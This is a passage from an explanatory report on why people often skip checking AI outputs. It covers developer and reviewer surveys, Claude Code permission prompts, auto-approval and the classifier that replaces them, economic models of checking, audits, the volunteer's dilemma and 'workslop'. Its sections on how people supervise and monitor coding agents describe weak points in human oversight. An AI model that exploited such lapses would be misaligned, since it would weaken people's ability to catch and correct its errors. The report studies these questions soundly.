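A developer can also check AI-written code before anyone else sees it. Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers online in October 2025 for its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar reported that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% say they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap.

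The survey's wording may exaggerate the gap. A developer who thinks AI code is right 99% of the time and checks nineteen changes out of twenty doesn't "fully trust" the code or "always check" it. The 52% who don't always check could include many such people. The share who say they always check is much higher than the 15–20% among students and workers in the Policy Institute's survey. Developers may check more because programs are easy to test, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

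When developers commit code without checking it, tests and a colleague's review may still follow, but the danger is that author and reviewer each rely on the other to check. In the study by Newman and colleagues, one interviewee described authors who push out whatever an agent produced and expect others to be "the checks and balances". About 24% of respondents said that, at least half the time, an author couldn't explain or justify a change. 49% of respondents thought this had become more common since AI-assisted coding, while 26% thought it had become less common. In open-source projects, much of the resulting work falls on the maintainers.

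Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. More than half of respondents (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving AI-written requests. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written request and 19.4% would block a human-written one. They were also more likely to accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving AI-written code than human-written code (55.2% compared with 28.5%), and less likely to accept test coverage.

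The logs show little sign of any such strictness. People took part in reviewing about the same share of agent-written and human-written pull requests on GitHub, and comments on AI-authored code increased only modestly at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers may read AI-written code more closely without commenting more. They may also overstate the difference, especially because Rahman and colleagues asked everyone about both kinds of pull request, which invites people to contrast them.

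### Permission prompts in Claude Code

People who let an agent work on their computer make many more decisions than a code reviewer does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time.

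A 97% approval rate doesn't show how many prompts people read. If three commands in every hundred deserve a refusal, a user who reads every prompt and refuses those three has the same approval rate as one who refuses three at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. To tell careful approval from habit, researchers have to plant a dangerous command and see whether users refuse it, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, discussed below.

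The 39% shows at least that users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. A plan is probably easier to judge than a technical command, and rejecting it early can prevent a lot of wasted work. But users may also reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the gap between 39% and 3% is a poor measure of how much more carefully they read plans.

Users can let Claude Code act without approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median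 turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This makes sense for much of programming, because users who watch the whole task can notice a mistaken approach that looks harmless one command at a time, and they can still test the finished program before anybody relies on it.

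The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence that users watch Claude carefully, because they also interrupt for other reasons. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stop Claude to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns. In the other turns, they may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching.

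The two trends may also come from different people. Some experienced users could approve everything automatically and rarely look, while others watch closely and interrupt often. The averages would be the same as if every user did a bit of both. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users tend to attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they paid no more attention.

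The figures also don't show that experience changed users' behavior. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged nearly five a day or more. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have found the auto-approval setting yet.

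Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more reliable agent needs fewer corrections, so the drop in interventions doesn't necessarily mean that staff were neglecting to check its work.

Claude also runs inside other companies' products, where people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. A person who is involved may also be giving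 instructions without checking anything.

The evidence does not show that all experienced users neglect supervision, or that all of them supervise carefully. Whether monitoring an agent's overall work can replace approving each step also depends on what the agent is doing. A user can review and fix a faulty function afterwards, but may be unable to recover a deleted database or recall an email to a customer. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' products as irreversible, but a single such action can do serious harm.

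On 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. An AI classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default on these plans from the following week. It still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

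Many users will therefore now rarely do the kind of checking that the 97% approval rate measures, but human reviewers may have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that users of automated review on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests than other users, though this may be because more productive developers were the first to switch.

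## When checking is worth its cost to the person who does it

People can have good reason to skip a check. Checking takes time, and when most outputs are right, most checks find nothing. Someone who approves a hundred routine commands a day may lose less from an occasional bad one than from the time it would take to read them all.

### A rule for a single user

Let *L* be the user's loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of one check, both in dollars. A check helps only if the output is wrong (probability *e*) and the check exposes the error (probability *d*). On average it saves *e* × *d* × *L*, so a user who considers only their own costs will check when

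*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, an uncaught error costs the user $200 and a check costs $10. A check prevents $12 of losses on average, which is more than it costs, so the user checks. The user's expected cost per output falls from $20 to $18, made up of $10 for the check and $8 for the 4% of outputs that are still wrong.

The rule can explain why people who distrust an AI still don't check its output. With the same *e*, *d* and *c*, a check is worth doing only if an error would cost more than $167. In the Policy Institute's survey, most people who described the effect of AI errors said it was a minor inconvenience at most. If a typical error costs $20, a check saves $1.20 on average, so someone who values their time at $30 an hour should check only if it takes less than 2.4 minutes.

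A user who follows the rule may also choose a weak check over a strong one. Suppose a quick read costs $1 and exposes 20% of errors. It saves $4, for a net gain of $3, compared with $2 for the $10 check. After the quick read, 8% of outputs are still wrong, so adding the $10 check would save at most $9.60, which is less than it costs. The user stops at the quick read and leaves twice as many errors as the $10 check would.

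### How a better model can let more errors through

Now suppose a new model halves the error rate to 5%, and the $10 check is the only one available. The check now saves only $6, so the user drops it. The user's expected cost falls from $18 to $10, compared with $14 if they kept checking. But the share of wrong outputs rises from 4% to 5%, so anyone who receives the outputs gets a quarter more errors. The rule leaves out recipients' losses unless those losses also affect the user.

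| Error rate *e* | What a check saves | User's choice | Outputs still wrong | User's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.00 | Check | 4.0% | $18.00 |
| 9% | $10.80 | Check | 3.6% | $17.20 |
| 8% | $9.60 | Don't check | 8.0% | $16.00 |
| 5% | $6.00 | Don't check | 5.0% | $10.00 |
| 3% | $3.60 | Don't check | 3.0% | $6.00 |

The user stops checking when the error rate falls below *c*/(*dL*), or 8.3% here. After that, recipients are better off than with the original model only if the error rate is below 4%. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on both sides of the 8.3% threshold. This user would check Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was wrong 9.6% of the time, and 3.8% of its answers would still be wrong after checking. They wouldn't check Gemini 3 Flash, so the 4.4% of its answers that were wrong would all reach recipients.

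This result does not hold in general, because it assumes that every error costs $200. Suppose losses are spread evenly between $0 and $400. With the old model, the user checks the 58% of outputs where an error would cost more than $167, and 6.5% of all outputs remain wrong. With the new model, the user checks only 17% of outputs, but recipients still get fewer errors, with 4.5% of all outputs remaining wrong. A better model can increase the number of errors only if many outputs have stakes just high enough to justify checking the old one.

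Formal models also differ on whether AI can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites a model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in which a person chooses between two actions and processing information takes effort. In that model, machine predictions never reduce the average quality of decisions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), by contrast, people put in less effort as the AI gets better. In one version of the model, they work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut their effort so much that productivity drops.

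### When workers delegate and when they check

The simple rule assumes that the user has already decided to use AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who could also do the task alone. The worker chooses what share of tasks to give to the AI and how much effort to spend checking the results. More effort exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns. When a check exposes an error, the worker redoes the task without the AI.

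The net gain from checking a delegated task is then

*e* × *d* × (*Lp* − *w*) − *c*

where *p* is the probability that the worker does the task correctly and *w* is the cost of doing it. This is the private rule with a smaller reward, because fixing an error takes work and can fail. In the first example above, if the worker has a 75% chance of getting the task right and doing it costs $30, the check saves $7.20 instead of $12 and no longer pays.

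Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and workers who succeed 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution that employs them. The institution also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, for example through higher pay. The paper defines worker quality as the institution's gain from the worker's output minus its share of that cost.

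Delegating without checking lowers a worker's chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units. A worker who would need more than 1.4 units of effort to do the task alone therefore prefers to delegate without checking. Three workers with different abilities illustrate this.

| Worker | Effort the task takes | Best choice for the worker | Chance of success | Quality without AI | Quality with AI |
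|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, poor at checking | 2 | Delegate without checking | 65% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Slow, good at checking | 2 | Delegate and check | 80% | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Fast, poor at checking | 1 | Work alone | 75% | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The first worker gains 0.6 units by delegating, while the institution loses 2.0, because the worker has less to lose from a failure. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or misinformed.

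Small differences in ability can produce large differences in behaviour because, for a given amount of checking, every delegated task changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. The worker therefore delegates everything if the change is positive and nothing if it is negative. As the fast worker gradually gets better at checking, they reach a point where they switch from doing every task alone to delegating every task, and their checking effort jumps from zero to about 75% of the maximum. Their chance of success falls from 75% to 74%, and their quality also falls slightly. At that point, delegation is worthwhile for the worker but not yet for the institution.

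The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is less abrupt, because in the main version of the model, checking effort rises gradually from zero as the worker's skill improves. It can still jump if a little checking achieves almost nothing, or if even a light check is a lot of work. The switch to delegation is also more gradual in a version that adds a penalty for heavy AI use, or when results are averaged over tasks of varying difficulty. Real workplaces may therefore see smoother changes than the main version predicts.

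A more accurate AI can reduce quality in this model too. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the fast worker who is poor at checking starts delegating without checking. Their chance of success falls from 75% to 70%, and their quality from 7.2 to 6.2. The slow worker who already delegated without checking does better. Tight deadlines can also lead people who would rather work alone to delegate without checking, because they no longer have time to do the task themselves.

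These losses depend on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI is at least as accurate and no more expensive to use, delegation can't make quality worse than it would be without AI, even if nobody checks. Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make the effects visible, so the sizes of the gains and losses are weak evidence about real workplaces.

They also show how to fit the model to real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. A reading counted as correct only if it matched experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, which got 14 right by itself. Reading with the AI took about a third less time. The formulas imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better to work alone, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues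 present the exercise only as an illustration. It can't test whether people choose the best amount of checking, because it assumes that the clinician did in order to estimate how much the clinician values accuracy.

### Checking by companies with repeat customers

A company that sells AI answers may check them to avoid losing customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that run AI agents to buy answers from a model's developer, check them to some degree and resell them. The customers can't see how much a company checks, but they leave for good after one false answer (a hallucination).

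The company follows the private rule, with *L* equal to the profit it expects from the customer's future business. If a check cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% and the customer is worth $200 in future profit, the company will spend up to $12 on the check. If the customer will never return, the company won't check, however much harm an error might do. Customers therefore have to pay more than the model and the checks cost, because otherwise the company has no future profit to lose and so no reason to check.

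In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, companies check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, so they predict heavier checking and higher prices in fields such as law and medicine. In a numerical example, companies can choose between a cheap AI model that hallucinates 20% of the time and a more expensive one that does so 13% of the time. When fewer than 26% of customers have high stakes, companies buy the cheap model and make up for some of its errors with more checking. Above 26%, they buy the better model. Iyidogan and Ozkes report that the hallucination rate falls below 2% at the highest level of checking, but their formula and numbers give about 5% for the cheap model and 3% for the better one.

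In both this model and Huang and colleagues' model, the person or company that checks may lose less from an error than others do. Repeat business narrows that gap, but only if customers notice errors, which Iyidogan and Ozkes assume they always do. If customers noticed only half of the errors, the $12 check would be worth roughly $6 to the company. Customers who rarely check are especially likely to miss errors, so a company has less reason to check outputs for the customers who depend on it most. The paper contains no data on whether companies in law or medicine check more.

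### Experiments on effort and rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh costs and benefits when they decide how far to rely on an AI. They ran five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the AI also showed its route. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

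The first experiment (340 participants) varied the size of the maze. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on a 25 × 25 maze than on a 10 × 10 one. An explanation that highlighted the AI's route reduced this overreliance on a 50 × 50 maze. It made no clear difference on the 10 × 10 maze, as the researchers had predicted, or on the 25 × 25 maze, where they had expected a reduction.

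In the second experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route. This comparison included 170 new participants and 170 from the first experiment. In an exploratory follow-up, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and overreliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw that version, and the AI was wrong on three of each person's test mazes, so the zero comes from about 45 decisions.

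In the fourth experiment (114 participants), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the test mazes, so the larger bonus made a perfect check worth up to 12.5 cents, or about 38 seconds' pay at the experiment's basic rate. The smaller bonus made it worth less than a second's pay. Highlighting the route had more than twice the effect of the 50-fold increase in the bonus (2.47 compared with 0.93 in the statistical models).

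In the last experiment, 76 people said how much pay they would give up to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy maze, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results all fit the private rule, but most also have a simpler explanation. A highlighted route makes checking easier, but it also makes mistakes easier to see, so overreliance could fall even if people checked no more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, not how often they checked, so their data can't show whether people checked more often or spotted more errors when they did. The bonus is the best evidence that people choose how hard to look, because it changed neither the maze nor the explanation.

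Even the bonus result comes from a game with low stakes and no chatbot. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is a more recent test with a chatbot and money at stake. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

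In the first of these three experiments (812 participants), the money reduced requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and the share of questions answered correctly rose from 10% to 17%. The second experiment reminded people of the stakes before every question. Requests fell similarly, from 5.27 to 4.53, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Asking the AI took no effort, so saving effort can't explain why people asked less when money was at stake. They may have had doubts about the AI that they acted on only when an error would cost them money.

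Most of the reliance remained even when there were stakes. People with access to the AI declined to answer 2% of questions in the first experiment with stakes and 8% in the second, compared with 21% and 41% of those without access. These results support the idea that incentives matter, but Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people asked for advice and gave an answer, not whether they checked the advice. They also didn't vary how much effort a check would take.

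### Other reasons people might not check

People may weigh costs sensibly but misjudge how often the AI is wrong. In the first experiment with stakes, participants who had the AI and money at risk reported an average confidence of 73.5, compared with 37.7 for those who had no AI. If 73.5 is read as a percentage chance of being right, they could expect to earn an average of 4.7 cents per answer. But about 83% of the answers they gave were wrong, and they lost about 6 cents per question when declining would have cost nothing. Answering made sense given their confidence, which may itself have been reasonable, since the researchers had picked questions on which the chatbot would fail.

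At a confidence of 37.7%, the average answer loses money, yet people without AI declined only 21% of questions. Some of them may have been sure of a few answers and unsure of the rest, which the average confidence doesn't show.

People learn about errors largely by checking, so a mistaken belief about the error rate can last a long time. Someone who stops checking a reliable chatbot may not notice when it performs worse on a new kind of task. In Huang and colleagues' model, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who think it succeeds 70% of the time delegate too much, and more of them fall below the institution's standard.

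Another possibility is that people never consider whether to check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with giving a calculator one step of a problem while keeping control of the rest. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong, and secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. Combining payment for each correct answer with feedback improved performance, but faulty AI answers still made people less accurate.

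That result doesn't rule out the cost-benefit account, which predicts that incentives will reduce overreliance, not eliminate it. A small payment may be too little to justify the effort, or people may have trusted the AI too much. But Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rarely declined to answer even when AI advice appeared unrequested. Without money at stake, the advice reduced the share of questions they declined from 35% to 1%. AI advice can therefore affect whether people answer even when they didn't choose to consult it.

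People may also intend to check but lose attention when errors are rare, especially over a long session. They would then catch a smaller share of the errors even if they still looked at each output and tried just as hard. This differs from the private rule, under which people choose to check less often when the error rate is lower.

Some people care about how relying on AI makes them look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), such concerns reduced the share of participants who followed AI recommendations by 4.5 percentage points. Participants knew the recommendations were 85% accurate but replaced some with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Counting embarrassment as a cost would make the rule fit this result, but if researchers can add a new cost whenever people behave unexpectedly, the rule no longer predicts anything.

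To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary the chatbot's error rate and record each check, such as every time someone opens a source. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the error rate fixed within each experiment and didn't tell participants what it was, while Marcoccia and colleagues used a chatbot that was almost always wrong. Neither study therefore tested whether people check less when a model improves.

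In such an experiment, some participants could learn the true error rate. If they had misjudged it, their checking should soon change; otherwise, it should change little. Others could see the question "Do you want to check this answer?" after every answer, so that it gave no hint about which ones to doubt. If that alone led to many more checks, people had probably been overlooking the decision. If people opened just as many sources after a long run of correct answers but missed more errors, they were probably paying less attention.

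## Who pays for checking and who pays for missed errors

Someone who judges the odds perfectly may still skip a worthwhile check, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a consultant sends AI-written figures to a client. One figure in ten is wrong, a check costs $10 and exposes 60% of errors, and an uncaught error does $200 of damage, of which the consultant and the client each bear $100. A check prevents $12 of losses on average, but it saves the consultant only $6, less than the $10 it costs, so the consultant skips it. Together, the two are on average $2 worse off per figure than if the consultant had checked.

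Checking the figure when it arrives would also cost the client $10 and save them only $6, so neither the consultant nor the client checks it. With these numbers, the consultant would check only if they bore more than 83% of the loss.

The client and the consultant could make a deal in which the client pays $5 towards each check and each of them gains $1. But the client would need to know that the consultant had checked, and a checked figure looks the same as an unchecked one. A deal is also harder when the losses fall on many people. If an error would cost ten readers $10 each, a check would gain each of them only 60 cents, which is hardly worth negotiating over.

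Whether a check is worth making also depends on who makes it. The sender can usually check for less, because they have the chat, the sources and some idea of what the AI was asked to do. If the client has to reconstruct all this and a check costs them $15, it costs more than it would save the two of them combined.

Rewarding volume gives people more reason to leave checking to others. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) points out that a developer who submits AI-generated code without checking it finishes sooner and raises their contribution count, while a reviewer has to do the checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes something similar in science, where checking shifts from authors to peer reviewers, who can't realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis.

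### Audits and fines

An audit can make up for the part of the loss that the sender doesn't bear. Suppose an auditor finds a missed error with probability *a* and fines the sender an amount *F*. A missed error then costs the sender $100 + *aF* on average, and the sender checks when

0.10 × 0.60 × ($100 + *aF*) > $10

This happens once *aF* reaches about $67. A fine of $200 is enough if the auditor finds a third of missed errors, but the fine has to be about $1,333 if the auditor finds only one in twenty.

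Audits also cost money. Suppose the auditor uses the same $10 check, finds 60% of the errors in the figures it examines, and audits only after the damage is done. Getting the sender to check is worth $2 per figure, so auditing more than one figure in five would cost more than it gains. At one in five, the auditor finds 12% of missed errors, and the fine has to be about $556 to get the sender to check.

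Careful senders pay these fines too, because 4% of figures are still wrong after a check. The auditor could instead fine people for skipping the check. Skipping saves the sender $4 (the $10 cost minus the $6 benefit), so an expected fine of just over $4 per skipped check is enough to deter it. But the auditor would need evidence that somebody checked, and a click on "approve" is poor evidence.

The probability *a* is hard to estimate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of legal penalties, accounts for how provable an AI error is once it has occurred, but notes that no benchmark or certified procedure exists for measuring this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This makes errors easier to prove, but how much easier is unknown. An auditor that uses the same base model as the sender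 may also miss the same errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that companies claiming independent review could have to show that their reviewing model comes from a different family.

People may work differently when an AI judges their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran an online experiment in which some workers knew that an AI would evaluate them and others expected a human. Those with the AI evaluator produced more, but the quality was lower after adjusting for quantity. They also used outside tools such as language models more often, though this didn't appear to explain the difference.

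An audit that deters people today may stop working as AI improves. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models a peer reviewer who can decline a request, do the work, or accept and shirk with the help of AI. The payoff from shirking is

*R* + *ψγ*(1 − *p*) − *ℓp*

where *R* is the payoff without AI's help (negative in this model), *γ* is the AI's capability, *ψ* is how much that capability is worth to the shirker, *p* is the chance of detection and *ℓ* is the penalty. As *γ* rises, so does the payoff, unless detection is certain. Without detection, some reviewers who used to decline start to accept and shirk once the AI is good enough, so the journal finds more reviewers but gets less effort from each on average.

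Stronger incentives are not always better for an employer either. In the model by Huang and colleagues, changing workers' incentives can help the employer over one range and harm it over another.

In law, penalties may already be high enough to make lawyers check AI outputs. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions outweigh the burden of checking. It cites court orders as evidence, but no counts of how many lawyers check.

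Insurance also affects who pays for a missed error. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and other insurers have filed to exclude AI-related losses from their policies, and US states have approved most of the filings. Lloyd's and Munich Re, however, have begun to offer dedicated AI cover. A company without cover bears more of its own losses, so it has more reason to check. But if it can't afford to compensate the people it harms, they bear the loss, and a larger fine adds little to its incentive to check.

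### When several people could check

Adding reviewers can make each of them less likely to check. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the general problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In his game, *n* people decide at the same time whether to act, and anyone who acts gives up *c*. Each person loses *L* unless at least one of them acts. For checking, *L* is the loss per person that one check would certainly prevent, whereas in the earlier examples a check might find nothing.

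If everyone checked, each person would prefer to leave it to the others, but if nobody checked, each would prefer to do it. When people can't coordinate and all behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to skip the check with some probability *q*. At that probability, checking and skipping must be equally attractive:

*c* = *L* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the loss from skipping multiplied by the chance that all the others skip. Solving for *q* and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that nobody checks, (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The table shows the results when a check costs a fifth of the loss.

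| Possible checkers | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

If a check costs $10 and a missed error costs each person in a group $50, each person's expected cost is $10 whatever the size of the group, because skipping the check has the same expected cost as doing it. Five people therefore have a combined expected cost of $50, partly from duplicate checks and partly from missed errors. If they named one person to check, the total would be $10.

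These results depend on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same costs and losses, cares only about their own, can't see what the others do, and bears the full loss. If five people instead split a single $50 loss equally, each would lose only $10, so nobody would gain by paying $10 to prevent it. Reviews also usually happen in sequence. A last reviewer who can see that nobody has checked has a strong reason to check, so the risk that nobody checks is greatest when each person wrongly assumes that someone else already has.

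Experiments support only part of the theory. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell, although the theory predicts a rise. Small departures from the theory are enough to cause this. If each of ten people checked 25% of the time instead of 16%, the chance that nobody checked would be only 6%. The experiment didn't involve AI outputs, and people in an office may find it easier to assume that a colleague has checked.

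Paying several people to check an output doesn't guarantee that they will do the work. *TRUST* (2025) proposes a system in which many auditors vote on steps in a language model's reasoning, and warns about "rubber-stamp" auditors who approve everything. Since 70–85% of the steps are correct, such an auditor would be right most of the time without checking any. *TRUST* argues that if enough auditors approved everything, the share of wrong steps that pass could nearly double.

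*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models overloaded peer review and finds that self-interested scientists take part in a voluntary remedy less than would be best for everyone.

### Workslop

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the term in September 2025, after surveying US desk workers online that August and September. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted that some work they sent might be workslop. BetterUp gives the sample size as 1,150 in some places and 1,004 in another.

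Respondents estimated that they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance, but nobody measured the time. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers combined these estimates with self-reported salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month for an employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

The $186 monthly cost seems to apply only to employees who received workslop. If all 10,000 employees lost that much, the total would be about $22 million a year. If only the 40% who received workslop did, it would be roughly $9 million, or about $75 a month per employee across the whole workforce.

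In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) objects that the survey doesn't show what people would have received without AI. Someone who sends careless AI work might have sent careless work anyway, and the AI version could be better. The survey also asked about bad AI-generated work but not about how much time good AI-generated work had saved. Its question covered any work that respondents believed was AI-generated and found unhelpful, low quality or seemingly low effort. An accurate but long-winded memo could therefore count, as could a bad memo that a person wrote but the recipient thought was AI-generated.

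In its one comparison with work done without AI, BetterUp says each instance took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. In the accountancy publication AB magazine, Liebscher, who spoke about the research, compared the time with what it would have been if the sender hadn't used AI. If this means recipients would have spent about an hour and a half on work the sender had done without AI, then AI accounts for only 18% of the time, and the company's annual cost falls from $9 million to about $1.6 million. But this comparison is also a guess by respondents, and it leaves out any extra documents people send because AI makes them easy to produce.

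Other surveys suggest that some work moves to the recipient, but they don't show how much. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 of about 990 respondents described AI as moving work downstream. Fourteen objected to colleagues who sent unreviewed output with a warning attached. One said of a request to verify AI content that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". A warning helps if it leads the recipient to check, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking and may increase it, because the recipient knows less than the sender about where the content came from.

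Many senders don't warn recipients that they used AI. In their 47-country survey, Lockey and Gillespie (2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*) report that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, but the survey can't show how much of this came from fixing other people's AI output.

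If companies measure only the time that senders save, they will miss the time others spend checking outputs and correcting missed errors. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which errors missed in review cause rework later. It concludes that productivity statistics based on average savings per task can overstate what an organisation gains.

### Who reviews AI-written code

The burden of checking is easier to see with pull requests than with office documents, because one person submits the work and another has to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more results from what appears to be the practitioner survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-written pull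 requests from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 61% and a major problem for 26%.

Respondents described doing work they would normally expect the code's author to do. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer about how their reviewing had changed, 62.5% mentioned more active checking, such as running the code themselves or testing unusual cases. Others had to ask what the change was for or who would maintain it. Rahman and colleagues call the lack of explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt".

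The survey didn't measure how many hours this takes, and people who find AI-written requests annoying may overstate the burden. Rahman and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from logs of 278,790 review conversations, studied by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds probably mean more work, but some could be quick requests for the agent to fix its own mistake.

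Reviewers can return some of the work of checking to authors. Of the respondents, 66.5% wanted automated tests to pass before they would review an AI-written request, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a request with a vague AI-generated description, and 51% said the same of a very large request that the author hadn't broken up. An author who skips the preparation risks getting no review, a penalty somewhat like the fine in the earlier example.

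These requirements work only while they are hard to fake. An agent can write a detailed description and hundreds of tests in minutes, and one respondent complained of generated tests that miss critical cases but make coverage look perfect. Reviewers then have to check the tests as well. Some projects instead ask for a person who can explain the change. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined, and 74% of these policies required human involvement.

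Stricter entry rules can also harm careful newcomers, who have no track record to show that they check their work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the estimated rate without AI-generated contributions. Some of the rejected changes may have been bad, so the drop doesn't show how many good contributors were turned away.

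### Will unverified AI use grow?

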